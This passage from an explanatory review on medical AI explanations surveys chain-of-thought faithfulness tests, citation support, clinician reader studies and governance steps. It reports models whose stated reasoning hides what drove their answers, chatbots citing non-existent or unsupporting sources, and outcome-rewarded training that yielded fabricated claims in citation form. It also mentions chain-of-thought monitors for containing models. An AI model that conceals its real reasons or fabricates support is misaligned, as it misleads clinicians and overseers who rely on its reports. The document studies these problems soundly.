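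The same team also had the models quote the part of the question behind each reason, then blanked out that part and asked again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the reasons, which Afolabi and colleagues interpret as likely evidence that the reasons were unfaithful. This is weaker evidence than the hint test because a patient often has several signs of the same disease, and a doctor who didn't know about one of them would usually make the same diagnosis.

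Misleading text can also enter a real patient record, for example when doctors copy a mistaken diagnosis from one note to the next until it looks like established history. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) imitated this by adding one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. The sentence either gave invented clinical evidence for a wrong option or just asserted that the option was correct. The study tested two open models, whose full chain of thought is readable, and GPT-5.4, whose chain of thought is hidden. For 1,153 questions, it also checked whether the visible answer mentioned the misleading sentence.

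| | R1-14B (open) | OSS-120B (open) | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option after invented evidence | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Chose it after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Visible answer did not mention the evidence | 10% | 54% | 52% |
| Visible answer did not mention the assertion | 73% | 93% | 87% |

The bare assertion changed more answers than the invented evidence did, and the visible answers mentioned it less often. Such an omission matters when the misleading sentence influenced the answer, as it often did. Of the visible answers that did not mention the assertion, 61% to 88% had chosen the wrong option, compared with 2% to 15% of those that did not mention the invented evidence.

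The chains of thought were much more informative. In the two open models, they left out the misleading sentence in only 2% to 19% of cases. But a clinician may never see this text, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the full chain of thought of their leading systems, as Linzmayer and Elhadad note. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that users may instead see a summary by a smaller model or a label such as "analysing".

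Even a full chain of thought can leave out something that influenced the answer. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 chains from R1-14B that ended with the wrong option but never mentioned the misleading sentence in the question. They cut each chain at several points, attached the first part to the original question without the misleading sentence, and had the model finish each partial chain 30 times. When the misleading sentence contained invented evidence, the probability of the wrong option typically reached 50% once the model had received about a third of the chain. The sentence had therefore affected reasoning that looked independent of it. This was a small experiment on one model, and the sentence may affect other models differently.

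### Changing a patient detail

Researchers can also change a fact about the patient and see whether the written steps reflect the change. Xu, Gao and colleagues did this with 14 models, most of them small and open, in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026). In one question about preventing acute mountain sickness, they changed "acute" to "chronic". The model's steps still discussed acute mountain sickness, and its answer stayed the same.

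The team made similar changes to age, sex, severity and symptoms, such as replacing "reports fever" with "does not report fever". In 72.9% of cases across the 11 models whose text the team could examine, the steps did not mention the new detail and the answer did not change. Two clinicians reviewed a sample and found that the original answer was still defensible after 98.5% of the changes, so keeping it was usually not a mistake. But a physician reading the steps would expect them to describe the patient in the question.

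Deleting or altering some of the written steps before the model answered also barely changed accuracy. Nine of the models did about as well, on average, when they wrote no steps. Xu and colleagues call such text "decorative", meaning that it does not drive the answer. They do not claim that the text always misdescribes what drove the answer, and they accept that it could still help a reader check the answer.

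These results may not apply to the largest current models or to harder cases, where a model may need the written steps to reach an answer. They do suggest that accuracy is a poor guide to faithfulness. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that correct answers to clinical questions often had less faithful reasoning than incorrect ones, possibly because a model that can answer a question directly relies less on the steps.

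### Monitoring is a different use

Even if a chain of thought is an incomplete explanation, developers can search it for warning signs, much as an auditor uses heat maps to find patterns worth testing. According to Linzmayer and Elhadad, OpenAI's August 2026 plan for containing its next leading model relies on monitors that read the chain of thought and interrupt high-risk activity. The plan suggests that OpenAI considers the text useful for monitoring, but it doesn't show that a physician can learn from it why a model chose a diagnosis.

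Linzmayer and Elhadad used their medical questions to test whether a second language model could identify answers that the misleading sentence had changed. They used a setting at which it wrongly flagged 5% of answers to the original questions. It caught 46% of the changed answers when it read OSS-120B's chain of thought, and 78% after the researchers described what to look for. It never caught more than 32% from the visible answers alone. The researchers had developed the description from the same data, so it may catch fewer than 78% in new cases. Still, a hospital that receives only the visible answer seems to lose a useful check.

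Lack and colleagues want developers to stop asking models to give users reasons for their outputs. They argue that text resembling human reasoning can make a system seem to understand, which encourages people to defer to it. They add that even a faithful account of how a model reached a wrong answer may not lead people to reject that answer. The objection is strong when a clinician reads the reasons as a report of how the model reached its answer, but weaker when each reason is a sourced claim that the clinician checks. The next section describes experiments that test how written explanations affect the decisions of radiologists and primary care physicians.

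### Do cited sources support the claims?

Checking a medical claim is easier if the model cites a source for it, but the citation may be wrong, and a working link shows only that the source exists. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the intended decision.

*Trust, truth and transparency* compared the references chatbots gave when answering surgical questions and found that several chatbots often cited works that do not exist. Perplexity Research gave no invented references, but it averaged 38.5 references per answer. A surgeon who spent one minute on each would need more than half an hour to check a single answer.

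*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SourceCheckup, a system that tests whether the sources a language model cites support its claims. It collects the model's answers to medical questions, splits them into individual statements, and uses another language model to check each statement against the cited sources. An earlier version of the paper, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), reports that this checker agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) adds that the doctors agreed with one another less often.

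Wu and colleagues tested seven models on 800 questions, which produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources, and some sources contradicted the answers. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

The two GPT-4o figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster in certain answers. If they occurred at random, only about a third of answers with three statements would be fully supported, but just over half of all answers were fully supported. A physician who finds one bad citation therefore has good reason to check the others in the same answer. An unsupported statement may still be true, because a model can state a correct fact but cite the wrong article.

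Newer studies suggest that AI tools still cite sources that don't fully support their claims, even though some other citation problems have eased. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* put the same questions to ChatGPT in 2024 and 2026. The share of high-quality sources rose, but the share that fully supported the claims rose less, and that smaller increase could have been due to chance. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), which is not specific to medicine, found that AI research tools can link to working, relevant pages and still get the facts wrong.

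Training can teach a model to imitate good citation. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) counts a claim as fabricated if it has no citation or if none of its cited evidence supports it. The fabrication rate was about 19% to 21% for two models that looked up documents in the usual way, and 31.8% for a model whose training rewarded only the final outcome. That model kept the citation format but filled in claims from memory.

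### Links to the patient's record

A medical article cannot confirm that a particular patient has a fever, so some systems also cite the patient's own notes. These systems generally use retrieval, which *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes for medical documents. The software finds short passages close in meaning to the question and gives them to the language model, which writes an answer from them. If the answer links each claim to a passage, the clinician can open the passage and check the claim against it. This fits the FDA's criterion that clinicians should be able to review the basis for a recommendation.

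*A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* tested three ways for a model to link its answers about a hospital stay to specific sentences in the notes. The model can add citations as it writes, add them after writing the answer, or write only from sentences it has already been given as citations. Citations added afterwards cannot show where the claims originally came from, but a clinician can still use them to check whether the claims are true. This is another case where the reasons a model gives can support a claim without showing how the model arrived at it.

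The most visible fault is a citation to a real passage that does not support the claim. A model might write that a patient "has heart failure" and link to a note that reads "rule out heart failure". A clinician who opens the link will notice this quickly, but people often do not open links. Lack and colleagues cite research showing that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to a source. Clinicians may check more often when a patient's treatment depends on the claim, but a hospital shouldn't assume they will.

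A model can also quote a record correctly and draw the wrong conclusion from it. For example, it may rule out a heart attack because a note records no chest pain, but heart attacks can occur without chest pain. Opening the link to the note will not reveal this error, so the clinician has to judge whether the quotation supports the conclusion. *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education* similarly warns that a genuine citation to a published source may be irrelevant, insufficient or overstated.

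Omissions are the hardest fault to find because the answer has no link to what it leaves out. Retrieval may miss a passage that uses unexpected words, or the model may receive contrary evidence and leave it out. The answer can then be misleading even if every claim in it is true and properly linked. *Entity-centric evaluation of large language model responses for medical question-answering tasks* notes that overlooking details such as how long symptoms have lasted, or what other diseases a patient has, can substantially change a diagnosis.

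The written reasons can also omit a fact that affected the answer. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) measured how much each kind of information in a medical question influenced a model's answer. In one example, the patient's mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer, but the model's explanations never mentioned it.

Experts can measure what a model's reasons omit if they first decide what those reasons should contain. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* counted the reasoning steps needed to reach the correct answer and how many of them the model had written. A model that included five of six necessary steps would score 83%, even if the missing step was a check for a drug allergy. A physician at the bedside has no list of necessary steps, and so has to look beyond the linked passages, especially for evidence against the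 recommendation.

### A recommendation with three reasons

Suppose the 71-year-old man does have pneumonia and is now on his fourth day of antibiotics through a drip. A language model reads his record and the hospital's guideline, recommends switching him to tablets today, and gives three reasons. This example, including the guideline, is invented.

| Stated reason | Where the physician can check it | What the physician finds |
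|---|---|---|
| He has had no fever for 48 hours | His temperature chart | This is true, but he has taken paracetamol, which lowers fever, every six hours |
| The guideline allows tablets after 24 hours without fever | The guideline | It does, but only if the patient's need for oxygen is not rising |
| The fall in his C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, was the deciding factor | His laboratory results show the fall, but nothing in the record shows that it was decisive | The level fell from 180 to 95 mg/L |

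The first reason quotes the chart correctly, but the paracetamol makes it weak evidence that the infection is under control. The second cites a real guideline but leaves out one of its conditions. The physician reads the guideline, then checks the man's oxygen, which the model's reasons did not mention, and sees that he needed 4 litres a minute overnight, up from 2. The guideline therefore does not allow the switch, and the physician rejects the recommendation.

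The third reason combines a fact about the patient with a claim about the model. The physician can confirm that the marker fell but not that this determined the recommendation. A colleague might also have written "tablets tomorrow" in the record the previous evening, and the model might have followed that note, as models followed the hints in the experiments. Running the case again without the note would show whether the note changed the recommendation, but a physician on a ward can rarely do this.

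The physician does not need to know, because the oxygen reading is enough to reject the switch. The answer matters more to the governance programme, because if the model often repeats plans it finds in the notes, its agreement with a colleague should not count as a second opinion.

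## Do explanations help clinicians catch wrong outputs?

The physician in the invented example caught the error by reading the guideline and checking the man's oxygen. In experiments with real clinicians, explanations often raise average accuracy a little, but there is much less evidence that they help clinicians reject wrong outputs.

An explanation can raise clinicians' accuracy without helping them catch wrong outputs, because it may persuade them to follow the AI more often. A clinician who is less accurate than the AI would become more accurate by accepting every output, regardless of the explanation's content, but would catch none of the AI's errors. To tell persuasion from better judgment, researchers have to report separately what clinicians did when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

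### Heat maps and biased models

The University of Michigan experiment on acute respiratory failure came close to testing this. Between April 2022 and January 2023, Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. Each clinician read about several patients, including their symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and COPD were. They assessed two patients without AI output, three with a standard model's output, and three with a deliberately biased model's output. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the outputs, while the other 231 saw only the outputs.

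Malcom and Smith describe a biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The heat maps of biased models highlighted features irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in these older patients, which gave attentive clinicians a clue that something was wrong.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell with each model.

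| | Output only | Output and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 points, much more than the standard model raised it, and heat maps recovered only about 2 of those points. The 95% confidence interval for this recovery runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so heat maps may have helped somewhat or made things slightly worse. Even a 7.2-point recovery would have left clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were without AI. With the standard model, heat maps increased the gain in accuracy from 2.9 to 4.4 points, but this increase could also be due to chance, since the confidence intervals for the two gains overlap heavily.

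This result is more worrying than if the heat maps had been misleading, because they showed the model's actual fault. But to use them, a clinician had to recognise the coloured area as bone, work out that the model was responding to age, and decide that age was a poor reason to suspect pneumonia in this patient. Jabbour commented that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A plain sentence such as "high mainly because the patient is over 80" might have been easier to reject, but the experiment did not test one.

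### Four displays for skin disease

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separated right from wrong outputs more directly. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026) reports the same main figures from the version of the first paper that Nature Medicine published in August 2026.

The team asked 623 lay people whether moles in photographs were melanomas or harmless. It gave 153 primary care physicians photographs from a set covering 34 skin conditions and the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each. Everyone judged 12 images, both with and without AI. The team randomly assigned each person to one of four displays: the model's prediction and confidence alone, a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis as the prediction, or a written explanation by the language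 model GPT-4V.

For every lay participant, the AI was right on ten images and wrong on two. The table gives the change in these participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language model text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

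The more a display helped when the AI was right, the more it hurt when the AI was wrong, as we would expect if the displays persuaded people to follow the AI without helping them judge whether it was right. Language model text did best overall only because the AI was right so often. If the AI had been right on half the images and people had reacted the same way, text would have been the worst display and would have lowered their accuracy by about 4 points.

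Physicians, unlike lay people, are qualified reviewers, and their results look different. Without AI, their first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time, and AI raised this by about 21 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with language model text. Zewe writes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best when they saw only the prediction. This is true of the averages, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.268). The 95% confidence interval runs from an advantage of 20.7 points for the prediction alone to one of 4.4 points for text, so the experiment does not show that text is worse for physicians.

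When the AI was wrong, no display changed the physicians' accuracy much. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes expertise as a "firewall" against the AI's mistakes, but the physicians had almost no accuracy to lose. Each saw about 2.5 images with a wrong prediction and, at 11.5% accuracy, would typically have diagnosed only about 0.3 of them correctly without AI. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would count as unaffected.

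The low starting point also weakens the team's measure of deference. The team classified participants as deferential if they gave correct answers only on images where the AI was right. A physician who ignored the AI but knew little dermatology could easily meet this definition. This may partly explain why deferential participants were also less accurate without AI.

Results from 320 medical students who did the physicians' task are better evidence that expertise protects against wrong outputs. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. But the physicians' caution also kept them from making full use of the AI's correct outputs. The AI was right on about 79% of their images, but with its help their first diagnosis was right only about a third of the time. The correct diagnosis was among their three about 60% of the time, so many physicians seem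 to have added the AI's suggestion to their list without putting it first.

Language model text may have helped physicians judge their own answers. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with text and 0.08 without AI. This could be useful because a physician who knows when a diagnosis is uncertain can refer the patient to a dermatologist. When the AI was wrong, the other displays weakened the match between confidence and accuracy, but text did not. Text did weaken it for lay people.

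### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer benefit from written reasons. In the experiment, 101 US radiologists each read 20 cases, with a short history and at least one CT or MRI image, and typed in their own diagnoses. Some worked without AI, and the others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a short answer with little or no reasoning, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

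Radiologists who saw an AI's step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) than those who saw short answers. The second difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the team adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills.

The radiologists with step-by-step reasons also received better advice. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases (80%) when it gave step-by-step reasons and on 15 (75%) when it gave short answers. One more correct case in 20 can raise a group's accuracy by up to 5 points, so the better advice could account for much of the 7.2-point difference.

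Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, step-by-step reasons kept their advantage over short answers. But when they kept only the cases where all three kinds of output were equally right or wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasons and 89.6% with short answers, and the effect was not significant. They reasonably point out that this excludes the cases where AI support made the biggest difference. The benefit is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

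How often radiologists followed GPT-4's diagnosis is more informative about catching errors.

| GPT-4's output | Short answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

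The figures for the list of five show how often radiologists chose its top diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasons as with short answers.

Step-by-step reasons made radiologists more willing to accept a right diagnosis that came with a wrong explanation. This improved their reliance on the AI, since they did not accept more wrong diagnoses. But it suggests they weren't checking the steps very closely, because they followed right diagnoses at least as often when the explanation was wrong as when it was right. Comparing the rates across formats requires some caution, because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format and some may have been easier to spot.

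The list of five possible diagnoses was the most misleading format. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list seems complete, so readers stop looking for other diagnoses. Clinicians normally list possible diagnoses, and a hospital might well have chosen this format because it looks cautious.

A reviewer who rejects a wrong diagnosis must also find the right one. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, even though those given step-by-step reasons rejected about 70% of its wrong diagnoses. They changed some right diagnoses and often failed to find the right one after rejecting a wrong one. The earlier formula for review counts an override as a correction only if the new answer is right. Rejecting a wrong yes-or-no output automatically corrects it, but a radiologist who rejects "metastatic cancer" still has to work out what the patient has.

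### Gains that may not come from catching errors

Several other experiments report a benefit from explanations without showing that clinicians caught more errors. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave 222 physicians written advice on chest X-rays, with or without marks showing where the disease was. The marks raised the accuracy of internal medicine and emergency physicians by 5.7 percentage points. Radiologists gained 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

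All the advice was correct, so the best strategy was to agree with it every time. The experiment shows that accurate marks can help a non-radiologist accept good advice, but it can't show whether marks would help anyone reject bad advice. It is also only weak evidence that non-experts benefit more, because the two gains were not far apart.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports an experiment in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.1% with an opaque AI system and 83.8% with one that came with explanations. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased lungs, so the gain came from fewer false alarms and not from finding more disease. Specificity was about 68% without explanations and about 77% with them.

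An average can also hide differences between clinicians. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists averaged a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with AI that gave no explanations and 82.7% with AI that did. With explanations, 34 of them improved, 22 stayed the same and 20, about a quarter, got worse.

The kind of explanation may matter as well. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, summarise a 2024 X-ray experiment by Prinster and colleagues. Radiologists were more accurate, and more receptive to the AI's advice, when explanations were based on features of the image than when they were based on prototypes. They were largely unaware of this influence. Greater receptiveness helps only when the advice is right, so a hospital should not take it as a sign of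 better review.

Some research suggests that explanations can help clinicians judge when to rely on AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of 57 studies, describes an experiment with clinicians that varied whether the AI's recommendations were correct. Explanations improved performance, defined as accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. In 11 of the studies, clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence fairly well. But three of those 11 also reported problems such as over-reliance, particularly when clinicians found the explanations very reassuring or were short of time.

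### Advice about treatment doses

Experiments on treatment face a further difficulty because often nobody knows the best answer. Experienced doctors treating sepsis, for example, choose very different doses of fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for the same patient. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) therefore measured how much AI advice changed the doses doctors chose, without judging whether the new doses were better.

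In the experiment, 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed for 16 patients. For each patient, the doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI dose, or an AI dose with a list of the features that mattered most. Compared with prescriptions made without advice, AI doses changed the amount of fluid prescribed by an average of 90 ml an hour without the list and 85 ml an hour with it. The average change in vasopressor dose was the same with and without the list.

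The list of features therefore had no visible effect beyond that of the AI dose. It might still have helped doctors tell good doses from bad ones, but an average change cannot show this. Several doctors said the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues see a dilemma here, because AI may be most valuable when it finds patterns doctors do not recognise, and doctors may reject explanations based on such patterns. They also cite a non-medical experiment in which explanations made advice more influential, but good explanations had no more influence than poor ones.

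Researchers can still study errors by using doses that are clearly safe or unsafe. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes a simulation with six sepsis patients. Doctors examined a mannequin, reviewed the patient's data and prescribed their own doses before seeing the AI's. Doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with the researchers' safety ratings 93% of the time.

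In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, another simulation with six patients, doctors changed their prescriptions in 46% of 228 trials after seeing the AI's recommendation. Doctors whose own doses were unusual were not significantly more likely to accept an unsafe recommendation, so a hospital could not easily use doctors' normal prescribing to identify reviewers who are likely to be misled.

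A recent experiment offers more encouraging evidence that doctors can resist bad advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians six difficult cases of a type the AI system handled poorly. Physicians who always followed its recommendations would have chosen the best treatment in 31.8% of decisions. Those who saw simple recommendations chose it in 56.3%, and those who saw a less prescriptive type of advice chose it in 42.9%.

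Sivaraman and colleagues think the weak recommendations prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessments. If so, a plain recommendation can encourage critical thinking without a detailed explanation. The comparison with 31.8% shows that the physicians did better than the AI, but not that they did better than they would have without it.

### Liking an explanation is a different result

Clinicians often prefer explained outputs, and developers sometimes present this as evidence that the explanations work. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 doctors and medical students, 88% of whom agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. Participants compared eight ways of explaining an X-ray diagnosis against no explanation, and saw one right and one wrong AI diagnosis for each.

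Participants preferred a display that combined a box around the finding with a written report. They rated it 3.9 out of 5 for use in practice, compared with 2.6 for no explanation. Yet with this display, 32% of their own diagnoses were wrong and another 20% were partly wrong. Across all the displays, half of the participants trusted false AI diagnoses. Participants rated heat maps poorly, and heat maps also led to the most wrong diagnoses.

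Ratings did not match behaviour in two other studies either. Nagendran and colleagues found that doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness were unrelated to how closely the doctors followed the explained doses. Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists rated the three formats as about equally helpful, although accuracy differed between them.

Trust and acceptance are no better measures of success. In the Michigan experiment, more trust would have been harmful whenever the model was biased. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that explanations increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system. The systematic review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* found that explanations increased trust in four of seven medical imaging studies,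 had limited or no effect in two, and had an unclear effect in one.

*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) cites an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians on ordering blood products before an operation. Explanations in a clinician-friendly format received higher scores for acceptance, trust and usability than raw SHAP charts. These scores don't show whether the friendlier format makes good explanations easier to check or bad ones easier to believe.

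Barbu and colleagues also gave five people with healthcare backgrounds the same explanations of a heart disease model in a chat and on a dashboard. The participants had no clear favourite. The chat was easier to start using, while the dashboard showed the model as a whole alongside the individual patient. The study is far too small to show which would lead to better decisions.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

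If clinicians see the AI's answer first, they may look for evidence that fits it. Some researchers therefore recommend that clinicians commit to their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer.

In the dermatology experiment, half of the displays had participants diagnose the image alone before seeing the AI's answer. The other half showed the AI's answer first, then had participants reconsider the image with the answer hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in either order for both physicians and lay people. However, Xu and colleagues report that seeing the AI's answer first led to worse results when the AI was wrong. The share of deferential participants was also higher in that order, by an average of 8.4 percentage points among lay people (not significant) and by 19 points among physicians who saw language model text.

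This evidence is thinner than Xu and colleagues suggest when they call it "clear evidence" for deciding first, and thinner than Columbia DBMI suggests when it presents the result as a weak point in physicians' resistance to AI errors. Each of the eight combinations of display and order had about 19 physicians, so a 19-point difference amounts to about four people. The measure of deference also has the weakness described above.

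Other research offers some support for asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's output. Kraft and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people often deferred to wrong AI suggestions unless the software made them stop and think. In Kraft and colleagues' own study, eight sleep specialists marked brief disturbances of sleep in overnight recordings. When the specialists used AI to check their work after a first pass, they identified individual disturbances better with explained AI than with opaque AI, by a median of about 30%. Using AI from the start was faster, and most of the specialists preferred it. A hospital that asks reviewers to decide first may therefore have to allow extra time and expect some resistance.

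Deciding first could protect patients from the AI's errors but also waste some of its good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy when they arrived before physicians had formed a first hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. A physician already committed to a wrong diagnosis may dismiss a correct suggestion. Clinicians who decide first can still change their minds, however, as doctors in the sepsis simulation did for 46% of their prescriptions.

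### Why the experiments disagree

The accuracy of the AI's advice strongly affects the results. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a scoping review, found that whether the AI was correct and clinicians' attitude to AI had more consistent effects than clinicians' expertise or whether the AI explained itself. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment in which dermatologists' accuracy rose by 3 percentage points with correct advice and fell by 7 with incorrect advice. If these effects held, the AI would have to be right more than 70% of the time to help on average. An explanation that increases agreement can therefore look helpful in an experiment but do harm at a hospital where the AI is less accurate.

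Expertise matters because reviewers need knowledge of their own to check an explanation against. In Zewe's article, the dermatology study's lead author says that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while lay people may use the explanation to form an opinion. The difference between physicians and medical students fits this account.

But Nagendran and colleagues found little relation between doctors' years of experience and how closely they followed the AI. They also cite an experiment in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice on a skin problem. General practitioners know some dermatology, so basic medical training is not enough to catch such errors. Reviewers probably need to know enough about the particular decision to judge it without the AI.

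Experience with a faulty system may not help clinicians catch its errors either. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI system's suggestions. Its participants saw AI classifications and the outcomes of giving or withholding a treatment, but no patient histories. They did not know whether anyone had validated the AI, and may have assumed someone had. Clinicians with full records and a known history of errors might learn faster, but a hospital should not count on reviewers to discover a model's faults by using it.

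Explanations differ in whether they contain anything a reviewer can check. In the dermatology experiment, GPT-4V wrote reasons supporting another model's prediction, even when that prediction was wrong. In one case it justified a false diagnosis of melanoma by saying that the two halves of a harmless mole did not match. A lay person looking at a slightly uneven mole can easily agree, because the statement is too vague to test. In the radiology experiment, the step-by-step reasons referred to facts in the patient's history and findings on the scan, which a radiologist could compare with the case. This may partly explain why written reasons looked more useful there.

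An explanation is easiest to check when each part refers to something the reviewer can see and judge. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* interviewed radiologists about three ways of explaining an AI system that estimates how far a cancer has spread. One display let them verify individual lesions. It raised their confidence when it matched the scan and lowered it when it exposed an error, as appropriate reliance requires. But the display did not show how the system got from the lesions to the stage, so a radiologist could confirm every lesion and still miss a mistake in the final step.

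## How should a governance programme choose and test an explanation?

The experiments disagree partly because the same kind of explanation can work differently with another model, task or group of clinicians. A hospital can't tell from published results whether an explanation will help its own reviewers catch errors, but its governance programme can find out in seven steps:

1. Name the decision, the reviewer and the time available.
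2. List what the reviewer can check independently.
3. Choose a method that suits the data and the purpose.
4. Test whether the explanation is faithful.
5. Run a reader study that includes known errors.
6. Compare the results with limits agreed before the study.
7. Log overrides, and retest after updates.

### The decision and the reviewer

An explanation can be tested only if its goal is specific enough that some result would count as failure. "Help the physician on duty decide within three minutes whether to start antibiotics" is specific enough because it includes a decision, a reviewer and a time limit. "Help physicians understand the pneumonia model" is too vague. Setting a specific goal may also show that no explanation is necessary. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023) recommends that developers decide with users during design whether explanations are needed. In its examples,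 software that outlines structures in an image does not need them, but diagnostic software does.

Clinicians and developers should write the explanation's purpose together because they tend to want different things from it. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a study by Bienefeld and colleagues with 112 clinicians and developers. The developers wanted to interpret the model and find new patterns in the data, while the clinicians wanted reasons that fitted the patient and established medical knowledge. If developers work alone, they might build a good audit tool that is useless at the bedside. Clinicians might choose a display that is plausible but misrepresents how the model reached its output.

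The next step is to list what the reviewer can check in the time available. The physician treating the 71-year-old man can count his breaths, look at his X-ray, read his procalcitonin result and ask about his symptoms, but cannot check how a neural network weighed these facts. An explanation that cites a white patch in the right lower lung gives the physician something to check on the X-ray. If reviewers can't check any of the reasons in time, the explanation is unlikely to help with case review, and the programme should consider the other safeguards described below.

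### Matching the method to the data

The table gives a reasonable first choice for each kind of data, based on the strengths and weaknesses of the methods described earlier.

| Data | For case review | For model audit |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory values, vital signs and other risk factors | A point score or additive model. For an opaque model, feature scores with the comparison group named | Graphs of each input's effect, or feature scores from thousands of patients. Then change suspicious inputs and rerun the model |
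| Images | A box or outline from a model trained to locate disease, or named findings that the reviewer can correct | Heat maps from hundreds of cases and altered images. Then edit suspicious features, such as side markers |
| Signals, such as EEG | Labelled reference recordings beside the patient's own | Similarity scores across many recordings. Then add electrical noise or change the equipment |
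| Text | Claims linked to passages in the record or a guideline | Planted hints, deleted notes and changed patient details |

Feature scores and heat maps are quick to read, and Brankovic and colleagues consider them suitable for urgent settings such as intensive care. They also recommend displaying only highly relevant variables that clinicians can act on. By this standard, the display might omit a long hospital stay, even if it raised a patient's risk score, because nobody can undo it.

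It is better to show the inputs that contributed most, and mark those the clinician can change, than to show only the changeable ones. Showing only those keeps the screen short but can hide the reason a reviewer most needs to see, such as a pacemaker that raised the estimate for heart failure.
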